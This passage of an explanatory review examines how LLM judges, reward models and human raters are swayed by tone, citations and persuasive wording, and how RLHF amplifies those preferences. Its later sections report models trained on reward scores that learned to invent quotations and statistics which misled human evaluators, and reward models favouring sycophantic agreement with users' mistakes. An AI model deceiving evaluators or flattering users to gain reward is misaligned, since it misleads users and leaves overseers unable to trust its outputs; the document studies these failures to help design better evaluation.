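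Even so, this kind of error could be serious. Suppose the leaflet answer about antibiotics gave the title and page of a real medical guide. A judge that can't open the guide can't confirm that it exists. If it treats the guide as made up, the answer loses votes for including the citation that makes it checkable.

Other signs of support had less effect on the 2026 LLM judges. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence saying that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse answer. This changed 1 to 6 more verdicts per 100 than a plain repetition would. When told that 90% of people preferred the worse of two replies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy" and still chose the better one.

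The same sentence changed up to 27 of every 100 verdicts by typed decision models. Two of the most easily swayed, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, but the sentence changed only 6 of every 100 verdicts when Qwen was used as an ordinary LLM judge. Retraining a model to return probabilities may have made it more susceptible to claims about what other people think. Or writing an explanation may have made Qwen less susceptible, since the typed models write none. The experiment doesn't show which is right.

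The researchers also attributed the worse answer to a well-known recent model and the better one to an old, weak model. By their standard, this biased three of the eight typed decision models but none of the 2026 LLM judges.

The effect of padding has also reversed. When GPT-4-Turbo added redundant sentences to the better answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 86% to 95%, while the median for the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 85%. CALM instructs judges not to let length influence them but doesn't mention tone or citations. The newer judges may be applying the length instruction too strictly, or they may simply consider padded answers worse.

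CALM's test of broken reasoning turns the better answer's steps into nonsense, so a judge should switch its verdict to the other answer. The 2026 judges did so in 89% to 97% of cases, GPT-4o in 97% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 62%. The typed decision models did so in 88% to 99%, without writing any analysis. These are good results, but the nonsense is easy to spot. Lukassen and colleagues say they have no evidence that typed decision models can replace LLM judges for checking derivations.

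Style can still help an answer, despite the dislike of emotion. Lukassen and colleagues cite *JEV-as-a-judge* (2026), which tested Jev, a commercial typed decision model. Jev did not prefer the longer of two answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the answer it should reject was more elaborately written. They treat this as consistent with the strong effect of tone in their own tests. Both results show that style matters, but elaborate writing helped an answer that emotional writing would probably have hurt. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) likewise found that persuasive wording raised LLM judges' scores for wrong maths solutions by up to 8% on average.

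### Confident verdicts and shared mistakes

Typed decision models return probabilities, so a user can see what probability a model gave its verdict before a cue changed it. For most cues, the changes were concentrated among close calls. Excluding emotional tones and citations on the better answer, 30% of verdicts changed when the model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. A user could therefore send the uncertain cases to a second judge.

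That safeguard fails for emotional tone and citations, the cues that matter most here. Among verdicts that the models had given with a probability above 0.9, adding an emotional tone to the better answer reversed about half, and adding a citation to it reversed 14%. A model's high confidence in a calm answer therefore does little to predict how it would judge the same answer in an emotional tone.

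Counting reversed verdicts also misses smaller effects. When tone, citations, claimed majorities or order were manipulated, the median model kept its verdict but its probability shifted by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. If a developer used the probability as a reward, these shifts would affect training even though the verdicts looked stable. This is the same problem as the shrinking reward gaps in JudgeBiasBench.

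Using several judges doesn't solve the problem of tone changing verdicts, because their verdicts tend to reverse together. When a change of tone reversed one LLM judge's verdict, it also reversed a second judge's in 81% of cases, compared with 10% when the first verdict had held. For a typed decision model and an LLM judge, the figures were 75% and 12%. If these reversals are mistakes, a majority vote among the judges would usually repeat them. But some of the rewrites may have made the better answer worse, in which case the judges were right to change their verdicts.

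### Do models share people's preferences?

A judge that stands in for human raters should perhaps react to tone as they do, even when their reaction has little to do with accuracy. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) compared human and LLM judges and, according to Lukassen and colleagues' summary, found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both.

Newer LLM judges seem to respond to references differently from people. Random links raised participants' trust in a study by Ding and colleagues, and irrelevant citations were associated with more votes in Search Arena. The 2026 LLM judges, however, heavily penalised invented citations. These results are not directly comparable, because the people saw working links to real pages and the judges saw made-up references in brackets. People might also have penalised the made-up references, such as one to Mandela's views on nesting.

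The comparison for tone has a similar weakness. Very positive answers did well in Arena's votes, while in CALM the better answer lost many verdicts after it was rewritten to sound cheerful. But in Arena, models wrote the cheerful answers in their usual style on subjects users chose, whereas in CALM a model was told to make answers about arithmetic sound cheerful.

A fair comparison of models and people requires giving both the same material, as Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did with speech in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*. They tested six models that judge how good a recording sounds, five of which can compare two recordings. To test emotion, they used recordings of ten speakers each reading the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. They set all recordings to the same loudness and trimmed the silence at both ends. Fifteen listeners, all native or near-native English speakers,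 compared a sample of the pairs. The table shows how often each group preferred the first version, with ties counted as half.

| Comparison | Judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Happy over neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad over neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| Richer wording over concise | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Louder over quieter (6 decibels) | 57.8% | 61.2% |

Judges and listeners both marked down sad voices, and the listeners did so more strongly. But three of the five judges significantly favored the happy recording, while the listeners leaned towards the neutral one. Training a speech system on those three judges' verdicts might make it sound livelier than listeners want.

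The listeners' preference is less certain than the judges'. They heard only 15 of the happy pairs, which would amount to about 112 judgments if the researchers spread them evenly. Even if the judgments were independent, 40.7% would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true figure could be close to 50%. The result for sad voices is much clearer.

The comparison of wordings is more relevant to written explanations. Huo and colleagues took 149 pairs of sentences with the same intended meaning, one concise and one richer, and had the same synthetic voice read both. The judges strongly preferred the richer version, though they were supposed to assess how the speech sounded. Length alone can't explain this preference. When the concise recording was padded with silence, it won only 41% of comparisons with the unpadded one, and when its words were repeated, it won 46%. The richer version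 still won 70% of comparisons against a concise recording padded to the same duration. Human listeners preferred the richer version only slightly, and that difference could be due to chance.

These results show that a model can react to the same emotion more favorably than people do, so a developer can't assume that a judge has the same biases as people. They don't concern whether a statement is true, and a preference for a happy voice may not extend to cheerful text.

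A judge's written reasons may not reveal the difference either. Huo and colleagues searched the speech judges' explanations for words about loudness, silence, repetition, richness of content and emotion. The explanations rarely mentioned one of these features even when it had changed the verdict. The judges described very different recordings in much the same general terms, so someone who read only their reasons could easily miss that the speaker's mood had decided the verdict.

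## Choosing a rating protocol

A rater asked "Which answer is better?" might pick the invented medical review but reject it if asked "Does the source support the claim?" The rating protocol includes the question, the scale, the material raters see, and the time and tools they have. Developers can change all of these more easily than they can change the raters.

### What to ask

Raters are usually asked which answer they prefer. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, tested how people answer this when they already know what is false. They showed 300 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of ChatGPT answers in four experiments. In two of these, both answers contained the same statements, but one showed true statements in bold and false ones crossed out in grey. In the other two, the question concerned an event too recent for ChatGPT to know about. One answer stated this limitation,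 the other was confidently made up, and the instructions warned participants that one of the two was false.

In one experiment of each kind, participants only chose the answer they preferred. In the other, they also had to say after each choice whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, and they had to wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong.

| Choice | Preference only | With a question about truth |
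|---|---|---|
| Unmarked answer over marked one | 60% | 51% |
| Confident falsehood over admitted ignorance | 70% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives the figures for preference only as 61% and 69%.)

Both versions contained the same false statements, so the first row doesn't show that participants preferred falsehoods. Participants commented that the unmarked version looked neater and that the marked one made fact-checking easier. When they had to judge truth themselves, the markings became useful, and the preference for the neater version disappeared. The nine-point drop could still be due to chance, because each participant made five similar choices, which provide less evidence than choices from five different people would.

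The second row is more troubling. The question about truth may have changed little because participants already knew that the confident answer was false. Those who chose it answered the question correctly 85% of the time, so their choice seldom made them wait. Yet on a five-point scale, the same group rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at 4.8, and the importance of it providing information even if it is wrong at 1.25.

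Some participants may not have read closely. In the experiment with markings, people who had picked the marked version could find the right response on the page but still got 26% of the questions wrong.

A developer who wants to know whether the evidence in an answer supports it can ask raters directly. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues did this in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) for GopherCite, an early DeepMind model that attached a word-for-word quotation to each answer. Raters first judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it, and then said which of two answers they preferred. A quotation counted as support only if it convinced the rater, without any further information, that the whole answer was true.

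Raters who answered these questions responded to the evidence. To check this, the researchers took correct answers to factual questions and attached different quotations from the relevant Wikipedia page.

| Quotation attached to the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence | 3.5% |
| The page's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
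| The passage an annotator had picked as evidence | 83.5% |

An irrelevant quotation therefore earned almost no credit, whereas in Ding and colleagues' experiment, random citations raised trust. The difference may come from the question raters were asked, or from the fact that GopherCite's raters could read the quotation without opening anything.

Menick and colleagues report that when the same raters compared the model's answers with human ones, they often based their preferences on an answer's structure rather than its content.

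A quotation can also support a false claim, because the source may be wrong or may describe a fictional world. For this reason, GopherCite did no better than earlier models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. Accuracy therefore needs a separate score, from an answer key or from someone who knows the subject.

If raters give one overall score, the leaflet answer and the ward answer might both get 4 out of 5, the first for its evidence and the second for its urgency. Separate scores for accuracy, support and tone would show the difference, and the developer could decide afterwards how much each should count. But raters may let one quality affect their score for another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers whose only task was to find errors missed more of them in assertive answers. Having different raters score accuracy and tone might help,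 although the accuracy raters would still read the assertive wording.

### Comparing answers or scoring them

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo score answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose the better of two answers or call them equal. When the researchers converted the scores into choices by treating the higher-scored answer as the better one, the two methods gave different results for nearly 60% of pairs. Most of these differences involved ties.

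| Scores and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same result | 41% | 42% |
| One gave a tie, the other a winner | 45% | 49% |
| Gave opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Raters disagree even when they use the same method. When four people compared the same answers, the fourth matched the verdict of the other three 63% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. By that rule, people's scores and comparisons also matched 63% of the time. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore explain most of the 60%.

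The annotators' reasons don't show that either scoring answers alone or comparing them gets people to focus on substance. Bansal and colleagues describe a case in which annotators gave denser answers higher scores but chose by accuracy when comparing. In another, annotators comparing two answers preferred the dense one to a "dull" one, although the dense one had lost points for its density when scored alone.

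Persuasive wording seems to matter more when judges compare two answers than when they score each one separately, at least for LLM judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had a language model rewrite the other answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more deferential. The rewrites changed the judges' preference in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases with separate scoring. The figures were similar for all three kinds of wording and all four judges.

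Scoring has an unfair advantage in this test because it produces many ties. A judge that gave every answer the same score would never change its verdict, but it also couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. When two answers were equally good, their scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, while comparisons ended in a tie in only 2% to 7%.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. One answer followed three formatting instructions, and the other broke at least one of them but sounded assertive. When judges scored the answers, they favored the one that followed all three about as reliably as they had without the assertive wording. When they compared the answers, they became much less accurate, especially if the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions. However, a judge can check formatting just by reading the answer, unlike a claim about bacteria. Tripathi and colleagues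 also tested only open-weight models and no people. They didn't include a neutral rewrite, so they can't show how many of the 35% would have changed after any rewording.

Forcing a choice can also produce a winner when the judge would score the two answers almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on average, on a 10-point scale. The same models picked winners when they had to compare the answers, but their picks often changed when the comparison was repeated.

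There is a good argument for comparisons, though, which is that they tell strong systems from weak ones more consistently. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments by LLM judges to see how much of the variation in scores came from the systems that wrote the answers. Judges also disagree about which systems deserve high scores. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability can't rise above

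Limit = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges' disagreement about systems)

A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores reflected only the systems. More questions can't raise the limit, because neither term depends on the number of questions. Among current judges, the limit was 0.80 for questions from MT-Bench, a common chatbot test, scored on a general 0-to-5 scale. It was 0.986 for comparisons with both answer orders, so a single judge was enough. A developer needs to use both orders because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

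A judge that always prefers assertive answers would separate assertive systems from cautious ones very consistently, so a reliable judge can still be wrong. Anand's result is therefore compatible with that of Tripathi and colleagues, and whether raters should score answers individually or compare them depends on the question. Raters can score whether a quotation supports a claim without seeing a second answer. Comparisons work better for overall quality, provided that raters can declare a tie.

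### How the rubric shifts an LLM judge's scores

An LLM judge that gives scores usually works from a rubric, which describes what each score means. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed details of the rubric that shouldn't matter and measured how well the scores still correlated with trusted ones. They reversed or shuffled the standard order of 1 to 5, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals.

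Changing the order had little effect on large models. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on one benchmark was 0.57 with the standard order, 0.59 when it was reversed and 0.60 when it was shuffled. The change had a larger effect on the small model Qwen3-8B, whose correlation with GPT-4.1's scores on 320 answers fell from 0.66 to 0.55 with the reversed order and to 0.51 with the shuffled one.

Li and colleagues recommend unusual but orderly formats, such as a reversed list or letter grades, but their results don't support any one format for every judge. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o in most tests but generally hurt DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models. The shuffled order, which they advise against, gave GPT-4o its best match with human scores on one benchmark. It makes more sense to test several formats on answers with known scores before choosing one.

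A sample answer in the prompt had a larger effect. When the sample had a score between 1 and 4, three of the five judges tended to give other answers similar scores. A sample with full marks gave the best accuracy overall. Anand also found that switching from a general rubric to MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. These features all changed together, so the result doesn't show how much the reference answers contributed.

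For the antibiotics question, a sample answer would give the judge the fact that viruses cause colds, which it needs to reject the review answer. But someone has to write each sample answer, and nobody can write one for every question users will ask. Neither study tested whether a better rubric makes judges less susceptible to persuasive wording.

### What to show

Raters need something to check a claim against, but more material isn't always better. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) compared arguments with quotations, using questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. For each answer, a paid writer who had read the story wrote a short supporting argument and selected one to three supporting quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever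 a reader chose their answer, so those defending wrong answers had good reason to be convincing. For example, one question asked what showed a space pilot's humility, and the writer defending the wrong answer argued that the pilot didn't care for gold watches.

The 194 readers had 90 seconds per question and earned most of their pay from correct answers. They always had access to the full story, either on its own, with the quotations for both answers, or with both the quotations and the arguments. Readers were most accurate when they saw the quotations but not the arguments, and least accurate with only the story.

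Half of the quotations came from people defending a wrong answer, so the quotations didn't have to be chosen honestly to be useful. A writer can interpret a story freely in an argument but has to quote what it contains. Readers could also click a quotation to see it in context, which gave some protection against selective quoting. GopherCite's raters, by contrast, saw only the quotation and the page title.

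In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the readers said they mistrusted the arguments. Readers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Parrish and colleagues point out that the two writers worked independently, so neither could expose flaws in the other's case. A debate with replies might have helped readers more.

Raters should also get answers in the same form as users will. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had people rate pairs of chatbot replies to 100 prompts, either as text or as speech with the same words. Each reply got about nine ratings in each form. Readers and listeners preferred the same reply for only 53% of prompts, which is close to chance. Some of the disagreement probably comes from closely matched replies, on which two groups of readers would also have differed,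 but the study didn't measure how often that happens because it had no second group of readers.

Longer replies got higher ratings whether people read or heard them, but the effect was about 40% stronger in text. Readers' comments mentioned "detail" more often, while listeners' mentioned "user" and "help". Only readers can see at a glance that an answer is long and full of specifics. Listeners also can't click on a source, so developers who train a voice assistant on ratings of text may reward citations that its users will never see. The study didn't test this, since it didn't vary whether the replies were true.

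### How much time to give

A longer time limit helps only if raters can do something useful with the extra time. In pilots for Parrish and colleagues' experiment, readers were about as accurate with 60 seconds as with 120, and in the main experiment, most readers submitted their answer before the 90 seconds ran out. Reading 5,000 words takes roughly 20 minutes, much longer than any of these limits or the three minutes that Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators.

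How much time raters need depends on what they have to check. Finding out whether a medical review exists may take several minutes, but checking whether a quoted list of infections includes the common cold takes seconds. Showing raters the relevant passage may therefore help them more than doubling the time limit.

An invented example shows how many raters have to check. Suppose a question has a correct answer and a convincing wrong one. A share q of raters check the facts and always choose the correct answer. The rest don't check, and 70% of them choose the convincing wrong answer. Then:

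Share of votes for the correct answer = q + 0.3(1 − q)

The correct answer gets 37% of the votes if 10% of raters check, and 65% if half of them do. The two answers get equal votes when about 29% check, so the click rates of 22% to 28% in Kim and colleagues' experiment would be slightly too low for the correct answer to win.

A reward model fitted to these votes would reproduce the same preference. The Bradley-Terry formula would put the wrong answer's score 0.53 above the correct one's if 10% of raters check, and 0.62 below it if half check.

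People who check also make mistakes. If they choose correctly only 80% of the time, the answers draw level when 40% of raters check.

### Who rates, and how many

Single ratings are unreliable. If ratings of the same text by two people have a reliability of r, the average of k people's ratings has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Broukhim and colleagues found that a single rater's scores for text had a reliability of 0.24, which implies a reliability of 0.49 when averaging three raters' scores and 0.74 when averaging nine. For speech, the average of nine raters' scores had a reliability of about 0.80.

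Adding raters makes a result more repeatable, but it can also make the result less accurate if most raters don't check. When 10% of raters check in the invented example, one rater picks the correct answer 37% of the time, and a majority of nine picks it only 21% of the time. When half of them check, going from one rater to nine raises the rate of correct picks from 65% to 83%. A developer should therefore make sure that enough raters check before paying for more raters.

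Menick and colleagues rated a set of answers themselves and kept only the rater applicants who agreed with their preferences 85% of the time. This can remove careless people, but it also selects people who share the researchers' taste in answers. Testing whether applicants notice when a quotation doesn't support its claim would be closer to what the job requires.

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues suggest a similar test for ordinary users. A chatbot would show each user a falsehood and an honest admission of ignorance, both labelled, and learn only from users who chose the honest one. They acknowledge that testing users without their knowledge would be ethically doubtful. The filter could also change which groups of users the chatbot learns from. When participants in their last experiment had to judge truth, those with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, compared with 16%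 for those who had been to graduate school. The 16% figure comes from only 44 choices by about nine people, so it may not be reliable.

Expert raters are more likely to know the answer already. The researchers who voted in SciArena favored answers with varied sources rather than many citations. However, few developers can find a specialist for every topic.

### What checking costs

Labels take longer to collect when raters check the answers. If an unchecked comparison takes one minute and a checked one takes five, 1,000 hours of work produces 60,000 unchecked labels or 12,000 checked ones. The larger set is better for many questions, such as which of two poems people like more. But when a pair includes a convincing wrong answer, raters who don't check might choose it most of the time, so the larger set could be worse than having no labels.

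Scoring answers is often cheaper than comparing them. Five answers to one question need five scores, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons. Bansal and colleagues spent $150 on 24,600 scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 on 46,500 comparisons, running each comparison in both orders.

Developers can also save money by using fewer raters on pairs where raters are likely to agree. Broukhim and colleagues found that people agreed with each other more when an LLM judge gave the two replies very different scores. They suggest using two raters instead of three for those pairs, which would cut the cost of rating them by about a third. However, raters and the judge may both prefer a convincing falsehood, and that pair would then get fewer raters. Sending raters the pairs whose answers make conflicting factual claims would be a safer way to catch errors.

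A protocol that scores only accuracy and supporting evidence can also make answers worse for people who need kindness. The exhausted father would get the leaflet answer, because the score wouldn't reward kindness. One way to avoid this is to score tone separately and use that score only to choose between accurate answers. Tone could count for little or nothing on a plain factual question and for a lot on the father's message. The review answer would still lose, however kindly it was worded.

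## Checking what training on the scores does to answers

Even a slight preference for convincing answers can change a chatbot a great deal, because training repeatedly makes higher-scoring answers more likely. A better rating protocol can reduce this preference, but developers can find out how much remains only by comparing the chatbot's answers before and after training.

### How a small preference grows

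When developers train a chatbot to earn higher rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, since a chatbot without one may drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − b × distance from the starting model

Here b is the strength of the penalty, and the distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution. Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward / b), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers:

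Odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((rA − rB) / b)

With the invented weights from the first section, the medical review answer has a reward of 1.5 and the plain correct answer has 1.0. Suppose the starting model gives the review answer 10% of the time and the plain correct one 90%, so the odds are 1 to 9. If b is 0.25, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4. The new odds are 7.4 to 9, so the review answer, which is wrong, now appears about 45% of the time.

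| Penalty b | Odds multiplied by | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |

Raters would pick the review answer over the plain one only 62% of the time, but with a weak penalty, training on that preference is enough to make the model give the wrong answer almost every time.

The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives the review answer. If it does so 0.1% of the time, the same training with b at 0.25 raises the share to only 0.7%. Amplification therefore does the most damage on questions where the starting model's answers already vary.

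The example leaves out correct answers that are also convincing. Suppose 5% of the starting model's answers begin "No, without question" and then give the real reason, while 85% give the plain correct answer. The assertive correct answer has a reward of 2.5. After training with b at 0.25, it makes up 93% of answers, and the review answer falls from 10% to 3%. So a score that rewards persuasion can still make a chatbot more accurate if the chatbot can write answers that are both correct and persuasive. The chatbot can't do this when it doesn't know the answer, or when the score rewards agreement and the user is wrong, since a correct answer would then disagree with the user.

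### Picking the best of n answers

A developer can use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers to a question and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their most persuasive political replies this way.

If the wrong answer with the review always outscores the plain correct one, the user gets the wrong answer whenever it appears among the n candidates. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being wrong in this way, the probability that the user gets a wrong answer is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34% for 4 candidates, 81% for 16 and 99.9% for 64. If the correct answer always scored higher, the user would get a wrong one only when all n candidates were wrong, which happens once in 10,000 times with 4 candidates.

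Only the ranking counts here, so in this simple case a reward advantage of 0.01 does as much damage as one of 0.5. In practice, scores also vary with the exact wording, which partly masks a tiny advantage. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring of n candidates multiplies an answer's probability by n × Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the share of the chatbot's answers that score no higher. With 16 candidates, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and a median one about 2,000 times less likely. The damage therefore depends on how common wrong answers are among the very highest scores.

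### Reward tilt when the user is wrong

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement over correction, using factual questions from collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it, and public reward models scored all 128.

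A prompt's reward tilt is the mean reward of its endorsing answers minus the mean reward of its correcting ones. The tilt was positive for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. Positive tilts were slightly more common when the user challenged the chatbot. The rates were similar across reward models and question collections.

A positive tilt can arise even if the reward model doesn't favour agreement. A model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones should favour the wrong one about half the time, so failing to distinguish them on about 60% to 80% of the questions would produce the same result. Scoring the same answers after a neutral question would show how much the user's opinion adds. The cause makes little difference to the trained chatbot's accuracy, since the wrong answers get more reward either way.

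The researchers then tested whether tilt predicts the effect of best-of-n selection by splitting the prompts by the sign of their tilt and applying selection to answers from a different model. As n grew, the chatbot endorsed more mistakes on the prompts with positive tilt and fewer on the others. A result like this was almost certain because selection also uses reward scores, but it shows that tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. Across all the prompts, the chatbot also endorsed more mistakes after RLHF than before it.

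The average score can mislead when training is strong. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten answers endorsing the mistake score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. The endorsing answers average 0.3, so the tilt is negative. If the chatbot starts out endorsing the mistake 10% of the time, weak training (b = 2) lowers this to 8%, but stronger training (b = 0.5) raises it to 38% because the charming answers become much more common. An early check could therefore show endorsements falling in a run that later increases them.

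The tilt depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer, as well as how often. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs, 60% of raters prefer the endorsing answer, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices, the tilt is the average of the log-odds, (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.1. The negative value favors the correction, because the one pair in which almost every rater saw the mistake outweighs the nine in which a small majority missed it.

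### Wrong answers that people approved more often

People may notice flaws that a reward model misses, so a chatbot trained to get high reward model scores might produce answers that people reject. Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators on programming problems and on the questions about long passages described in the first section.

For the questions, the researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters in two ways, once with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model that predicted people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. For the programs, they trained a coding model of the same size. They had too few human judgments of programs to build a reward model, but a pilot had shown that people test a program with only two or three simple inputs. They therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest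 of its tests (there were 34 on average). The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

Evaluators then judged answers written before and after training, for 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. On the question-answering task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

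| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely increased. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were right less than half the time.

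The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes for both sets of answers, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, against 540 for the earlier ones). Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors when judging the trained model's output, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

The later answers shared several features with the medical review answer. On a question about free-to-read journals, the trained model supported the wrong choice with invented quotations full of percentages and sums of money. An evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Before training, the model's arguments were often irrelevant, or began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. The programs also became harder to read, which led evaluators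 to run simple tests that the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem.

### Faults in the training setup

Wen and colleagues present their result as arising naturally from ordinary training. Other researchers, who had hoped to build on the experiment, examined its code and came to doubt this claim.

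The critics found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length, before giving it to the model during training. For most questions, GPT-4o judged that the remaining text didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two choices and the argument to score. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When the critics repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the model had answered B 88.5% of the time.

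The critics then repeated the experiment that used the Arena-based reward, this time with a model that could read longer texts, instructions to reason step by step, and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the training with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. The code for the programming task cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in that task.

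The original researchers replied that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They said they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read a long article. According to the critics, the paper mentions neither the cutting nor the withholding. The researchers stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accepted that others might define "unintended" differently.

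The critique doesn't undermine the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers they saw, but it weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. In the question task, the model could seldom find the truth and the reward model could never check it, so the model could only learn to argue persuasively. This is an extreme case of a common situation, since reward models usually can't open sources. The critics' repeat of the experiment suggests addressing this by showing the source to both the chatbot and the person or model scoring its answers.

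### Training a model to be warm

Developers may also train for a pleasant tone directly rather than through ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations with chatbots and had a language model rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports a dataset of 1,617 conversations. The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples without a reward, so the study can't show whether training on raters' preference for warmth would have the same effect.

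The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between tasks and models. The "10 to 30" points in the abstract are well above these averages. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

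The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone didn't cause the mistakes, though cold replies are also more direct and concise, which may help accuracy.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the comparison should instead be with replies in their original tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, using either the original replies or warm rewrites of them. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three models.

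| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 46% | 55% |

On average, training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions, which may cause a model to lose some of what it knew.

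The two studies may conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the cold-style comparison used GPT-4o and models with 32 and 70 billion. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, only the smallest model also did worse on a general knowledge test. The later study also used about ten times as many conversations, and its tests of misconceptions and medicine were multiple-choice, which gives a warm model less opportunity to soften its answer.

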